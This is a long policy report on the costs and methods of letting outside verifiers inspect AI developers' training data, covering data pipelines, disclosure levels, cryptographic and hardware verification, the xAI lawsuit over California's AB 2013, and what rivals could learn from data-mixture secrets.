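# What it would cost AI developers to let outside verifiers inspect their training data

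## What a verifier of training data would need to see

Training data is the material an AI model learns from, such as text, code, images and biological sequences. Companies that build large models keep most of their training data private. A rule about what this data may include can be enforced only if a verifier outside the company can check compliance. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor, another state or an international agency. Its inspectors would need to see records, and sometimes data, that developers now guard closely. The cost to developers depends first on what the inspectors must examine.

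Suppose two states agree that no large AI model may learn from a defined class of dangerous biological data, and each wants to check the other. Their treaty could borrow a draft definition from *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The highest level covers data from which a model could learn what makes variants of potentially pandemic viruses spread faster, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than the natural strains. The lowest, which includes the vast majority of biological data, carries no restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues meant the levels for a different purpose, controlling who may obtain new data, and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), adopts the idea for that purpose too.

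Some evidence suggests that such a ban would have an effect. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, and of Evo 2, which models genomes, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did poorly on tasks involving those viruses. Some of the researchers who drafted the levels then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. Its predictions about such viruses improved, including predictions of which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Data that a developer adds after the main training run can therefore undo at least part of the effect of an exclusion, so inspectors would have to check the data used in every stage of training.

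### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Testing a developer's public products would be less intrusive than inspecting its training data, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why such tests fall short. They miss models that a state never releases, a dishonest developer might recognise the test and fake the results, and a model's behaviour does not settle how it was trained. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, current techniques also cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings, but outsiders could check the origin of its training data now or in the near future.

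Researchers have tried to infer from a model which texts it was trained on. Their method, membership inference, relies on a model's tendency to predict a text slightly better after training on it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran one official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. For comparison, they used the developer's own released run as a reference, which was identical except for the insertions. Even with this ideal reference, which no real verifier would have, their main test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of those it had not seen. The best variant they tried, which set a separate threshold for each subject area, caught 31.4%. Without any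 reference model, the tests did little better than guessing.

Those numbers come from a single model of modest size. Still, a test that misses most of the documents used in training cannot show that a document is absent. Collections are easier to detect than single documents, and 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting one the model had trained on. But this takes comparable documents that the developer certainly did not use, and a reference model close to the one under test. If the model under test is secret, only the developer could readily supply that reference model. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) shows that these tests also confuse a document with its near-copies, so a high score does not prove that the exact record was in training. That error is serious for an author who claims that a company used her book, but it matters less for the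 treaty, since a near-copy of a forbidden genome would presumably be forbidden too.

### The data pipeline and its records

The alternative is to follow the data through the pipeline, the steps from collecting raw material to training on it. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents these steps for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, and its figures indicate roughly what a closed developer's records might contain.

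The first step is collecting the data. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of the web by Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages. It also ran its own crawler for academic papers, which obeyed websites' opt-out files, bypassed no paywalls and collected 238 million PDFs. An inspector would search a record of this step, with its addresses, dates and crawling rules, for visits to databases of viral genomes. Publishers would look for their own sites and for ignored opt-outs. Rivals would study the crawler's priorities because, as Orr notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), outsiders do not know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discover pages or choose among them.

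Developers license some of their training data. In *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the developer Liquid AI labels each source of its fine-tuning data, the smaller set that shapes a model's behaviour after the main training, as proprietary, licensed or open. Each licensed source has a contract with a supplier that sets a price and terms of use. Competitors bidding for the same archives would like to know the price, and authors whose work the developer took without paying would like to know who was paid. To check the biological rule, a verifier needs only the suppliers' names and what they delivered, which would show whether a laboratory sold the developer experimental results on viruses.

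Filtering removes most of the collection. Rules about spam, length, repetition and language cut the institute's web documents to about 39 billion. A small classifier, trained on examples that the researchers had picked as good or bad, later scored the remaining documents for quality. Rivals would want those examples and the cut-offs. An inspector would want the filter for the forbidden class, and could test it on sequences of their choice. The log of removals raises a privacy problem. The institute used language models to find PDFs containing personal information that nobody had meant to publish, such as the details in a bank statement, and removed 4.9% of the PDFs then remaining. If a developer kept the removed texts as evidence of its filtering, inspectors would see that personal information.

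Deduplication removes copies. Exact duplicates made up 67% of the institute's remaining web documents, and two further passes, for near-copies and repeated passages, left 9.7 billion documents. Developers then put some repetition back, usually of text they rate highly; *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, calls repetition at this point "a design choice, not an accident". The number of repetitions matters to copyright owners because repeated text leaves stronger traces in the model. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the test began to detect most individual papers once the model had been trained on them between four and eight times.

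Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, is harder to trace to its source. It supplied about 13% of the data for one of the models in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). For *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom, a Korean company, had a small language model rephrase web pages. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using many open models to clean, rewrite, solve and check training material. A rival could copy the prompts and the choice of models. These details also interest the companies whose models wrote the text, since OpenAI, for example, forbids customers to use its output to build competing models. Rewriting also creates a loophole in the treaty. After a model paraphrases a paper on viral transmissibility, the new text may share no long run of words with the original, so a search for the original would miss it. The record therefore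 has to link each synthetic text to its source document.

Mixing sets how much of each source goes into training. The institute trained on 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from code, with mathematics, scientific papers and encyclopedias making up the rest. To choose these shares, researchers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted formulas that predict test results from the shares, and solved for the best mixture, with a limit on how often any source could repeat. A rival who saw the table of shares could skip that search, and the table is short enough to memorise. An inspector checking for biological data needs very little of it, just confirmation that the biological share is zero and the total, to be sure that nothing is missing.

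Finally, a verifier would need to see the order of training. The institute trained in three stages, a long general one and two far shorter ones with more selective data. In the middle stage of the Beam model, 45% of the data covered coding, 30% science and mathematics and 15% general knowledge, while 10% repeated earlier material so that the model would not forget it. SK Telecom and Liquid AI go further and rank material by difficulty. The verifier needs these details even though they are useful to competitors. The institute advises developers to save small, valuable sources for the middle stage, where they have more effect. A developer with a small amount of virus data would therefore do best to hide it there, where inspectors who read only the main corpus would miss it.

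Exact records of these steps may not exist. Orr describes dataset building as a series of ad hoc decisions that documentation later presents as an orderly process. Even the Allen Institute, which set out to be open, says the training mixtures it released are reconstructions of what its training runs had sampled.

### Five levels of disclosure

A verifier rarely needs all of this. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels of disclosure, from a description of the data to the data itself.

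| Level | What the outsider gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset information (1a) | A description of the contents and their processing | A statement of whether the data include personal information |
| Supply-chain information (1b) | An account of how the developer obtained the data, and from whom | A list of the datasets the developer licensed |
| Membership access (2a) | A yes or no for each document the outsider asks about | A novelist learns whether her book is in the data |
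| Subset access (2b) | Part of the data, or the instructions for generating it | A few hundred samples from each phase of training |
| Full access (2c) | The entire dataset for one or more parts of training | The complete corpus of the main training run |

At the levels of description, the two states in the example would exchange declarations that they had used no forbidden data, and each would have to take the other's word. Membership access offers more, and Shen and colleagues consider it the minimum for anyone who wants to learn whether a particular work or a person's own data went into training. They find that no current policy requires it. But somebody must check the answers to membership queries against the real data. "Contained in the data" is also vague. A search for identical strings misses paraphrases and translations, and models can reproduce a passage verbatim that never appeared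 in their training data. For dangerous biology, an inspector who asks about specific sequences also reveals to the developer which sequences are worth worrying about.

Subset access works well for finding common material but badly for finding rare material. If a fraction $f$ of the documents is forbidden and an inspector draws $n$ at random, the chance of missing all the forbidden ones is about $(1-f)^n$. The Allen Institute's final mixture held 3.87 billion documents. If one in a million of them, or 3,870, were forbidden, a random sample of a million documents would have a 37% chance of missing them all, and the inspector would need to draw about three million for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 39 were forbidden, the inspector would need about 300 million. It is then simpler to let software search every document, which is full access even if inspectors read only the hits.

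Cryptography can give a verifier some of the assurance of full access without the developer handing over the data. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the dataset, called a commitment, and gives it to the verifier. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it no longer matches if the developer later changes even one document. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system that uses commitments. The developer first commits to the dataset and the finished model, and proves that training on that dataset produced the model. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation over the committed data, such as a count of documents that match a list, along with a proof that the result is correct.

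Proofs of this sort have been too slow for large models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a faster method, in which the developer's system writes a signed entry for every training step and random replays of a few steps catch false entries. This slowed training by at most 19% on a model with two billion parameters, the largest tested and small by current standards. The claim at issue between the two states is that a developer left a document out of training, and the method can expose a false claim of this kind only if the verifier has the training data as well as the model.

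A commitment also covers only the data that the developer declares. To show that no other training took place, a developer would have to account for all its computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could do this by proving what each job in its data centres was, showing that none belonged to a forbidden run, and showing that the jobs add up to the centres' full capacity. Small jobs could still go undetected within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues therefore think that states could verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but they do not claim the same for a rule about 100% of it, which a developer could break with very little computing. A ban on a rare class of data is a rule about 100% of the data. So inspecting the pipeline could make cheating harder and riskier, but could not rule it out.

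### Four costs, and how to count them

Exposure could hurt a developer in four ways. The developer could lose trade secrets, which are information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Copyright owners could use the inspection records as the evidence they need to sue. The developer could breach its privacy duties by letting inspectors see personal data. Finally, an inspector could be a spy, or spies could steal information from the verifier even if its inspectors are honest.

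These costs depend partly on who receives the information. California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act both require a public summary, which reaches rivals, copyright lawyers and foreign intelligence services at the same time as the regulator, so developers have a strong reason to keep it vague. OpenAI's summary for California, as Orr reports, lists publicly available internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, which is roughly what outsiders would already have guessed. Confidential disclosure goes to a verifier who is legally bound not to pass it on, so it can be far more detailed and still do less damage. Letting inspectors search a full corpus on the developer's own machines may give away less than publishing one precise table. Bloomfield and colleagues point to a similar system for health research in England, OpenSAFELY, where approved researchers send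 their code to the patient records and take away only results that someone has checked, though nobody has yet run such a system at the scale of a large training run. The protection depends on the verifier's discretion and its power to refuse a court or government that wants the material.

A decision about inspection should depend on its marginal cost, meaning the loss it adds to what the developer would lose anyway through what rivals, courts or spies could learn. This can be much less than the total cost of the information getting out. A developer that has published its mixture, as the Allen Institute has, loses nothing by showing an inspector the shares. Courts can also force disclosure, but they do so unevenly. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) recounts that in *Kadrey*, a copyright suit by authors against Meta, the plaintiffs had to rely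 largely on public documentation and the model's outputs instead of inspecting which works each version had used. Yet the court did order Meta to produce one category of its later training data. If a verifier inspects data like that confidentially, the developer's legal risk rises little. It could rise a great deal if the verifier sees a complete list of works in the main corpus, which those plaintiffs never got, especially if the developer would not have drawn up the list without the inspection rule.

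Some information also leaks between rival states without inspections. Baker and colleagues list national intelligence work among their six ways of checking an AI agreement, and a state with a leading AI industry can assume that foreign intelligence services are already trying to get in. Admitting inspectors would therefore expose only the additional information that they could see and spies could not.

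## Three views on whether developers can afford inspection

Most public argument over these costs is about requirements milder than inspection. In December 2025 xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argues that revealing this information costs developers too much. California's supporters answer that the costs are exaggerated, or are a fair condition of selling to the public. Researchers who design checks for international agreements on AI tend to think the cost depends on how a verifier gets access.

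### Exposure costs too much

xAI argues that developers compete on data. In its complaint, as summarised by the law firm Goodwin (2026), xAI says that the quality and uniqueness of training data are central to how well a model performs, so developers invest heavily in finding good sources that competitors are not using and in keeping those sources secret. xAI describes the datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to the complaint as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

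On this reasoning, even a partial list of sources does harm, because a rival who knows where to look can collect the data itself. Suppose a developer finds, after months of trials, that an obscure archive of repair manuals makes its model much better at engineering. A competitor who reads the archive's name in a public summary can go straight to the owner without running those trials. AB 2013 also requires more than names. *When Courts Become The Regulator*, published by Mondaq, sets out many of the required topics, which include who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected them and how it modified them. The developer must also explain how the datasets further the purpose of the model, and an honest explanation would tell the competitor what the manuals are good for. xAI objects to this requirement in its complaint.

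xAI sets this loss against what it considers a small public benefit. The law "hands competitors a roadmap", it claims in a passage that appears in National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026), while consumers care far more about how well a product does its job than about technical details of its datasets. It also regards forced publication as a taking of its property without compensation.

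All of this concerns publication, not confidential disclosure to a regulator. xAI itself distinguished the two on appeal, according to a brief from its opponents, a coalition of scholars and civil society groups led by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026). The trial judge had relied on an earlier ruling about a law on drug companies. xAI replied that those companies report to a government agency, whereas AB 2013 makes developers tell the public. xAI drew the distinction to avoid a precedent, so it doesn't imply that xAI would admit inspectors.

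xAI's argument applies to inspection only if verifiers can leak secrets too. An inspector might later take a job with a competitor, a hacker might break into the agency, or a court might order the agency to hand over its files. Since a verifier needs to see much more than a public summary contains, each leak would also do more damage. Baker and colleagues, who support verification, accept part of this argument. They warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise information and power.

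### The costs are overstated, or a fair price

xAI's opponents reply that the company has never said what it stands to lose. It called the burden of the law "onerous and economically devastating", but the coalition complains that it did not explain what the burden is. The trial judge had a similar difficulty when he refused, in March 2026, to suspend the law while the case continues. (The appeals court heard xAI's challenge in November and had not published a decision by the 28th, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*) He accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets. But he found xAI's pleading "generalized, abstract", in words that appear in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The company had described the AI industry at large without showing how its own datasets differ from those of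 its competitors.

Two of those competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published their summaries without going to court. Mondaq infers that xAI now has to explain why its situation is different. OpenAI and Anthropic may have complied partly because a summary has to contain so little. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law does not specify how detailed the summary must be, and OpenAI's lists only broad categories of data.

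The coalition compares the summary to an ingredient label. A food company must list its ingredients but can keep its recipe secret. Likewise, the coalition says, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose what kinds of data went into a model and where they came from, but not the datasets, algorithms or source code. Swift (2026) reports that xAI compares its data to the secret formula for Coca-Cola. The two comparisons are compatible, since a can of Coca-Cola lists its ingredients. The parties disagree about whether a list of data sources is more like the ingredient list or the formula. The coalition adds that xAI itself likened training data to ingredients at a hearing in February 2026, when it was arguing for its trade secrets.

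Even if disclosure does cost developers something, these groups think the public is entitled to it. The law already makes drug makers reveal harmful interactions between medicines, which they have no commercial reason to do, and makes food producers list saturated fat, which they would rather not mention. The coalition argues that compulsory disclosure is valuable because companies would otherwise keep quiet. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the state's data disclosure law gives consumers facts they need to choose between AI products.

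The coalition's examples of those consumers include financial advisers, who owe duties to their clients and may need to know what data a model was trained on. They also include companies in regulated industries, which could be liable if an AI product they bought infringes copyright or breaks privacy law. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI already promise to cover some customers' copyright liability, which the coalition takes as a sign that developers recognise the risk.

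Outsiders may also catch problems that a developer has missed or would prefer to hide. AI researchers and two nonprofits made this argument to the appeals court. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they warned that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, copyrighted or illegal material, and benchmark contamination, which means the model has already seen the questions used to test it. Whitmer and Rashkovich's *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026) describes how researchers found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators, which was possible only because they could inspect it.

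Whitmer and Rashkovich, who work on the coalition's side of the case, also see xAI's resistance as part of a pattern in which industries describe disclosure rules as excessive or as an attack on trade secrets. Congress passed the main American law on food and drugs only after an untested solvent had killed more than 100 people. Food manufacturers fought nutrition labels for decades, drug companies called the rules that followed the thalidomide disaster overreach, and General Motors spied on Ralph Nader, who had exposed dangerous cars. Whitmer and Rashkovich believe each law made products safer.

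The comparison with drugs supports requiring more than a label. After thalidomide, drug makers had to prove that a product was safe and effective before they could sell it, and then report any harm it caused. The same reasoning could justify requiring much more of AI developers than AB 2013 does, including confidential disclosure to a regulator. Rashkovich seems open to going further, since he calls transparency "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling" in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

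Other supporters ask who should control this information. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large technology companies act as gatekeepers for knowledge about their own systems, and that transparency laws can disrupt that monopoly. It also argues that AB 2013 does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, complains that xAI obtained personal data, commercial information and copyrighted work from other people and claims them as its own secret.

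CAIDP also makes the argument closest to the earlier example of the biological treaty. Its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) describes removing certain training data as probably the best safeguard against the use of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. It adds that without information about the data, nobody outside can tell whether a developer has removed the dangerous material. If that is right, secrecy about training data also puts the public at risk.

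### The cost depends on how access is arranged

While the lawsuit is about what developers must publish, researchers who work on treaties ask how a verifier could check compliance without learning much else. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe this problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. A state has to reveal something to show that it is keeping an agreement, and an adversary may be able to use that information. They say the severity of the trade-off depends mainly on three things.

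How much a developer loses from an inspection depends partly on how sensitive the information is. In the treaty example, a developer would lose more if a foreign inspector learned its full data mixture than if the inspector learned only that the mixture contains no virus genomes.

The trade-off also depends on how specific the check is. A check that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might involve no trade-off. In practice, inspectors have often needed, or been able to get, information unrelated to the agreement. Harack and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacks a formal verification protocol partly because effective inspectors would have had to learn about the civilian biotechnology industry, perhaps including its trade secrets.

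The last is what the other side can find out on its own. An inspection does no further harm to security if foreign intelligence services already know everything it might reveal, though a state can rarely be sure what its rivals know.

Harack and colleagues write mainly about state secrets. They expect that methods good enough to reassure armies and intelligence agencies would usually protect commercial and personal information too. That is plausible for protection against theft, but it does not address what a court could order a developer to hand over.

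The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists several arrangements meant to reveal as little as possible. Confidential computing, a feature of the newest AI chips, lets two parties run a program they have both reviewed on data that each keeps private, and neither learns anything except the result. The board discusses using it to run secret tests on a secret model, but it might also suit the two states with the biological ban. One state would supply its training corpus and the other its list of forbidden sequences, and the program would return only the number of matches. The board cautions, however, that a state using all its means could probably break this confidentiality.

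Two states could also build a neutral data centre together, guard it jointly and run the most sensitive computations there. Harack and colleagues would combine such a centre with narrow-purpose verification devices installed in ordinary data centres. They think that, with serious effort, states could use this combination to verify rules about AI development in data centres within a few years. Experts disagree widely about verification hardware that rival states could rely on. According to the board, optimists think it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and pessimists think it is impossible.

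Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking an agreement. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Software could then analyse the readings confidentially. The other three rely on people, and are whistleblowing, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, and if it is narrow and non-public, an employee could report a forbidden dataset without disclosing the rest of the company's work.

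They also propose limits on the verifier. It would oversee only computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months, which would spare small developers. The devices would go through extensive vetting before anyone attached them to a chip. If a device could also enforce the rules, for example by shutting down a training run, several parties would have to approve its use, so that no single government could use inspection to control another country's AI industry.

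The obvious objection is that an arrangement safe enough for the developer may show the verifier too little. For example, power meters fitted to existing machines can measure how much energy the chips use, and similar monitors can measure how much data passes between them. But the board acknowledges that neither can show what the chips are computing, so a verifier could not use them to distinguish training on virus genomes from training on novels.

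A count of matches gives the verifier more information, but it can still miss paraphrases, and it is useless if the developer trained on a different corpus from the one searched. A program that both sides approved in advance also searches only for what they agreed on, whereas an inspector free to look around might notice an oddly named folder and ask about it.

A ban makes this worse because the developer has to prove an absence. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can easily show it has something, but may need a lot of evidence of different kinds to show it doesn't. They propose starting from what the state declares, searching separately for omissions, and checking whether the declared activities account for a known resource, such as all its computing power. Baker and colleagues also want several independent checks, so that one can catch what another misses.

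How well this would work is uncertain, since many of the technologies have not been built or tested against someone determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Methods that rely on people are closer to ready, but they may fail if the few employees who know about a violation are loyal or can lie well. A developer might therefore accept existing arrangements because they reveal little, which is also a reason for a verifier to refuse them.

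### Where the views part

The rest of the disagreement can be sorted into five questions.

1. What would rivals learn? xAI thinks a list of sources is enough to copy from, while the coalition thinks general facts about data do not give away the recipe. Both are talking about a public summary, not the exact mixtures and filters that a verifier might see.

2. What can the law compel? xAI calls forced publication an uncompensated taking. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a government may sometimes make the disclosure of trade secrets a condition of taking part in its market. It also notes that companies find it easier to claim protection for specific details than for general information, and a custody regime would need many specific details.

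3. Would the records reach copyright plaintiffs? The coalition counts artists' interest in payment as a reason for disclosure, while a developer may see in it the start of a lawsuit. Under AB 2013 an illustrator might learn the source of a dataset and the dates of its collection, as Popular AI explains, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. A verifier's records could amount to such a list. Confidential computing would not stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy.

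4. May inspectors lawfully see personal data? Privacy is one of the coalition's arguments for disclosure, because training data often contain personal information and models sometimes repeat it word for word. But AB 2013 asks only whether the data include such information. An inspector who opens the files would read the information itself, and the people it concerns never agreed to that.

5. Can a developer keep foreign inspectors from spying? Harack and colleagues think that workable compromises are likely for most of the agreements they studied. Baker and colleagues would first want experts to attack the proposed systems and see what breaks. Their caution matters most between rival states, where the inspectors' own government may be the one trying to steal the secrets.

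## What rivals would learn from data mixtures and curation methods

xAI and its opponents disagree about whether a list of data sources is enough to copy from, but an inspector might also see the mixture shares, filter rules, synthetic-data prompts, training order and the data itself. Some of these would help a competitor much more than others. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that a developer can admit to filtering its data without revealing the particular rule it uses, and the rule is what a competitor would want.

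### How developers find a good mixture

Developers use small models to search for a good data mixture, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, because they can't afford to train several full-size ones. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) explains that DoReMi, a method from 2023, adjusted the mixture while a small model trained and then used the final mixture for the large model. The Allen Institute's method instead compares many small models, each trained on a fixed mixture.

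Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, give the details. They sort the data into groups, such as web pages on one topic or code in one programming language, and write the mixture as a list of shares $p$ that add up to 1. They test each small model on 52 tasks in maths, code and general knowledge. For each task $i$, they fit a formula that predicts the error from the shares:

$$\hat f_i(p) = c_i + \exp(A_i \cdot p)$$

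Here $c_i$ is the error that remains whatever the mixture, and $A_i$ holds one number for each group of data, which is lower the more that group helps with the task. A solver then looks for the shares with the lowest average predicted error, subject to a limit on repetition:

$$p_j \le \frac{k N_j}{R}$$

The developer has $N_j$ tokens in group $j$, plans to train on $R$ tokens in total, and will not repeat any group more than $k$ times.

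Making this work takes some know-how. Small models with 30 million parameters ranked mixtures in nearly the same order as models with a billion parameters (a correlation of about 0.9), but models with 1 million parameters were less reliable (0.73). Chen and colleagues needed about three small models per group of data. An earlier method, RegMix, used 512 for 17 groups, according to *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026). The solver's exact answer also did worse in practice than one closer to the data's natural proportions, because the formula is only approximate. Chen and colleagues have published these lessons and their code.

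Developers choose filters by running ablations, experiments that change one thing at a time and compare the resulting models. There are far too many combinations of filters to test them all. To narrow the search, *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) labels each document on several dimensions, tests a filter for each label separately on models trained on 42.8 billion tokens, and then tries combinations of the filters that did best.

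Searching for the shares takes little computing compared with training a large model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens takes about $5 \times 10^{17}$ operations. In their longest test, Chen and colleagues changed the available data five times and recalculated the mixture after each change, training 832 small models in all. If each was this size, the search used less than a two-thousandth of the computing needed to train a 32-billion-parameter model, the larger Olmo 3 size, on 6 trillion tokens.

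The work around the search for a data mixture costs more than the search itself. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) notes that tiny models tend to give inaccurate answers about maths and code, so many teams experiment on mid-sized models instead, which many research institutes can't afford. Developers also pay for ideas that fail and sources they later drop, while a competitor who copies the result avoids all of these expenses.

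But a table of shares is less useful to a rival than it looks, because the best shares depend on how much data the developer has. Suppose code makes up 5% of a developer's data and 40% of its mixture. A training run as long as the whole collection would then repeat the code eight times. A rival with half as much code would have to repeat it sixteen times, and research that Chen and colleagues cite finds diminishing returns after about four. When Chen and colleagues changed the limit on repetition, the best mixture changed considerably. The best mixture also depends on the size of the model. According to *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), larger models do best with a bigger share of general knowledge and smaller shares of maths and code. A rival with different sources or a larger model would therefore have to repeat much of the search for the best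 mixture, though it could start from a good guess.

### How much better data helps

Chen and colleagues tested their mixtures on one-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Their best mixture took about 20,000 training steps to reach the performance that a mixture in natural proportions reached in 61,000. A serious competitor that copied the best mixture would gain less than this threefold saving, because it already tunes its own mixture and would save only the difference between the two.

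Filtering can bring gains of a similar size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter developed at Apple. The researchers scored 10 million web documents by their similarity to example questions from standard tests and trained a simple classifier to recognise the most similar ones. They then used the classifier to score a much larger collection and kept the top 10%. To compare this filter with others, they trained more than 500 models, the largest of which took almost $10^{22}$ operations. Models trained on data from their filter used between 35% and 55% of the compute (the amount of calculation in training) needed to reach the same average score with the best open filters.

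Much of that advantage came from choosing documents that resembled the tests. The researchers scored the models on the same ten tests that supplied the example questions, though with separate questions. When they chose documents by their similarity to 39 other tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 65.0% on the original ten, barely better than the 64.8% achieved with an open filter from 2024. The model whose documents were chosen to match the ten tests scored 66.5% on them, but it did worse on the other 39 than the model that used the open filter.

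That open filter came from *DataComp-LM*, a public project for comparing ways to curate web text, and it shows how short a valuable secret can be. The filter is a simple classifier trained to recognize good text using examples from two sources: a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language, and OpenHermes 2.5, a public dataset. Finding this pair took repeated trials. When the Apple researchers used the same two sources as the target for their own filter, the average score rose from 56.0% with no filter to 60.2%. Using code from GitHub as the target lowered the score to 52.3%. If the pair had been secret, an inspector could have given most of that gain away by naming the two sources.

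A filter's cut-off is less useful to a rival than the examples used to build the filter, because the right cut-off depends on the size of the training run. The Apple researchers estimate that a run of $10^{20}$ operations does best with the top 3% of documents, and a run a thousand times larger with the top 30%. A rival with a different compute budget would have to find its own cut-off.

Filters may eventually stop mattering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a raw sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, with five filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions however long it trained. But models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text if they trained for long enough. Large models even gained from extra documents whose words the researchers had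 shuffled. From further experiments with up to 7 billion parameters, Mohri and colleagues predict that, for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, raw text could beat a standard filter once training uses about $10^{30}$ operations. That is around a million times the computing used for the 32-billion-parameter model above, so filters should stay useful for some time, even if they help the largest models less.

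There is also evidence that better data improves models other than the one it was prepared for. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At the largest scale tested, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so a rival could benefit from a better dataset without copying anything else. However, these models were very small, and according to the post, large ones may benefit less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, but it presents its estimates as very uncertain.

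The value of training order and of synthetic data is harder to measure. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), a practitioner's essay, lists learning how to run the middle stage of training among the few recent improvements with a massive effect. The Apple experiments offer a hint about synthetic data because they included Nemotron-CC, an open dataset in which 1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion tokens are rewritten web text. A model trained on all of it did about as well as one trained on the best tenth of an ordinary web collection. But the rewriting may explain only part of that result, because Nemotron-CC also had better deduplication and the rewritten text may include reworded test questions, which the researchers had no good way to remove.

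### What rivals already know

An inspector can leak only what competitors don't already have, and much about data mixtures and curation is already public. The Allen Institute has published its data sources, the share of each, its training stages and its method of searching for a mixture. DataComp-LM released its web collection and filter, and FineWeb documents its filtering extensively. Nemotron-CC even describes its rewriting scheme, which rephrased the worst documents once and the best in five different styles.

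Orr notes that closed developers have effectively not disclosed the composition of their licensed, labelled and user-generated data, or how they judged whether it was suitable. Outsiders can't tell how much better these developers' methods are than the open ones, but the performance of open models gives some indication. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that the best closed models are about three to six months ahead of open ones, citing work by Epoch AI. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck infers from the small gap that AI companies don't have many important technical secrets. He thinks the data mixes that open-model makers keep private matter little.

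Both points deserve somewhat less weight here. Buck is interested in information that helps with safety, while a competitor wants other things. He also notes that open models have probably learned a lot from the outputs of closed ones. So their makers can be further behind in know-how than you would guess from their models' scores.

Employees also carry know-how between companies. One of the researchers behind the Apple filter now works at Anthropic, and Buck says he often hears gossip about one AI company from friends at another. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that draws on consultations with experts about how training techniques leak, identifies casual conversations and conference talks as major risks that technical controls can't deal with alone. Information therefore already leaks without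 inspectors, but they could make the problem worse because a record with exact rules and numbers is more useful than a rumour.

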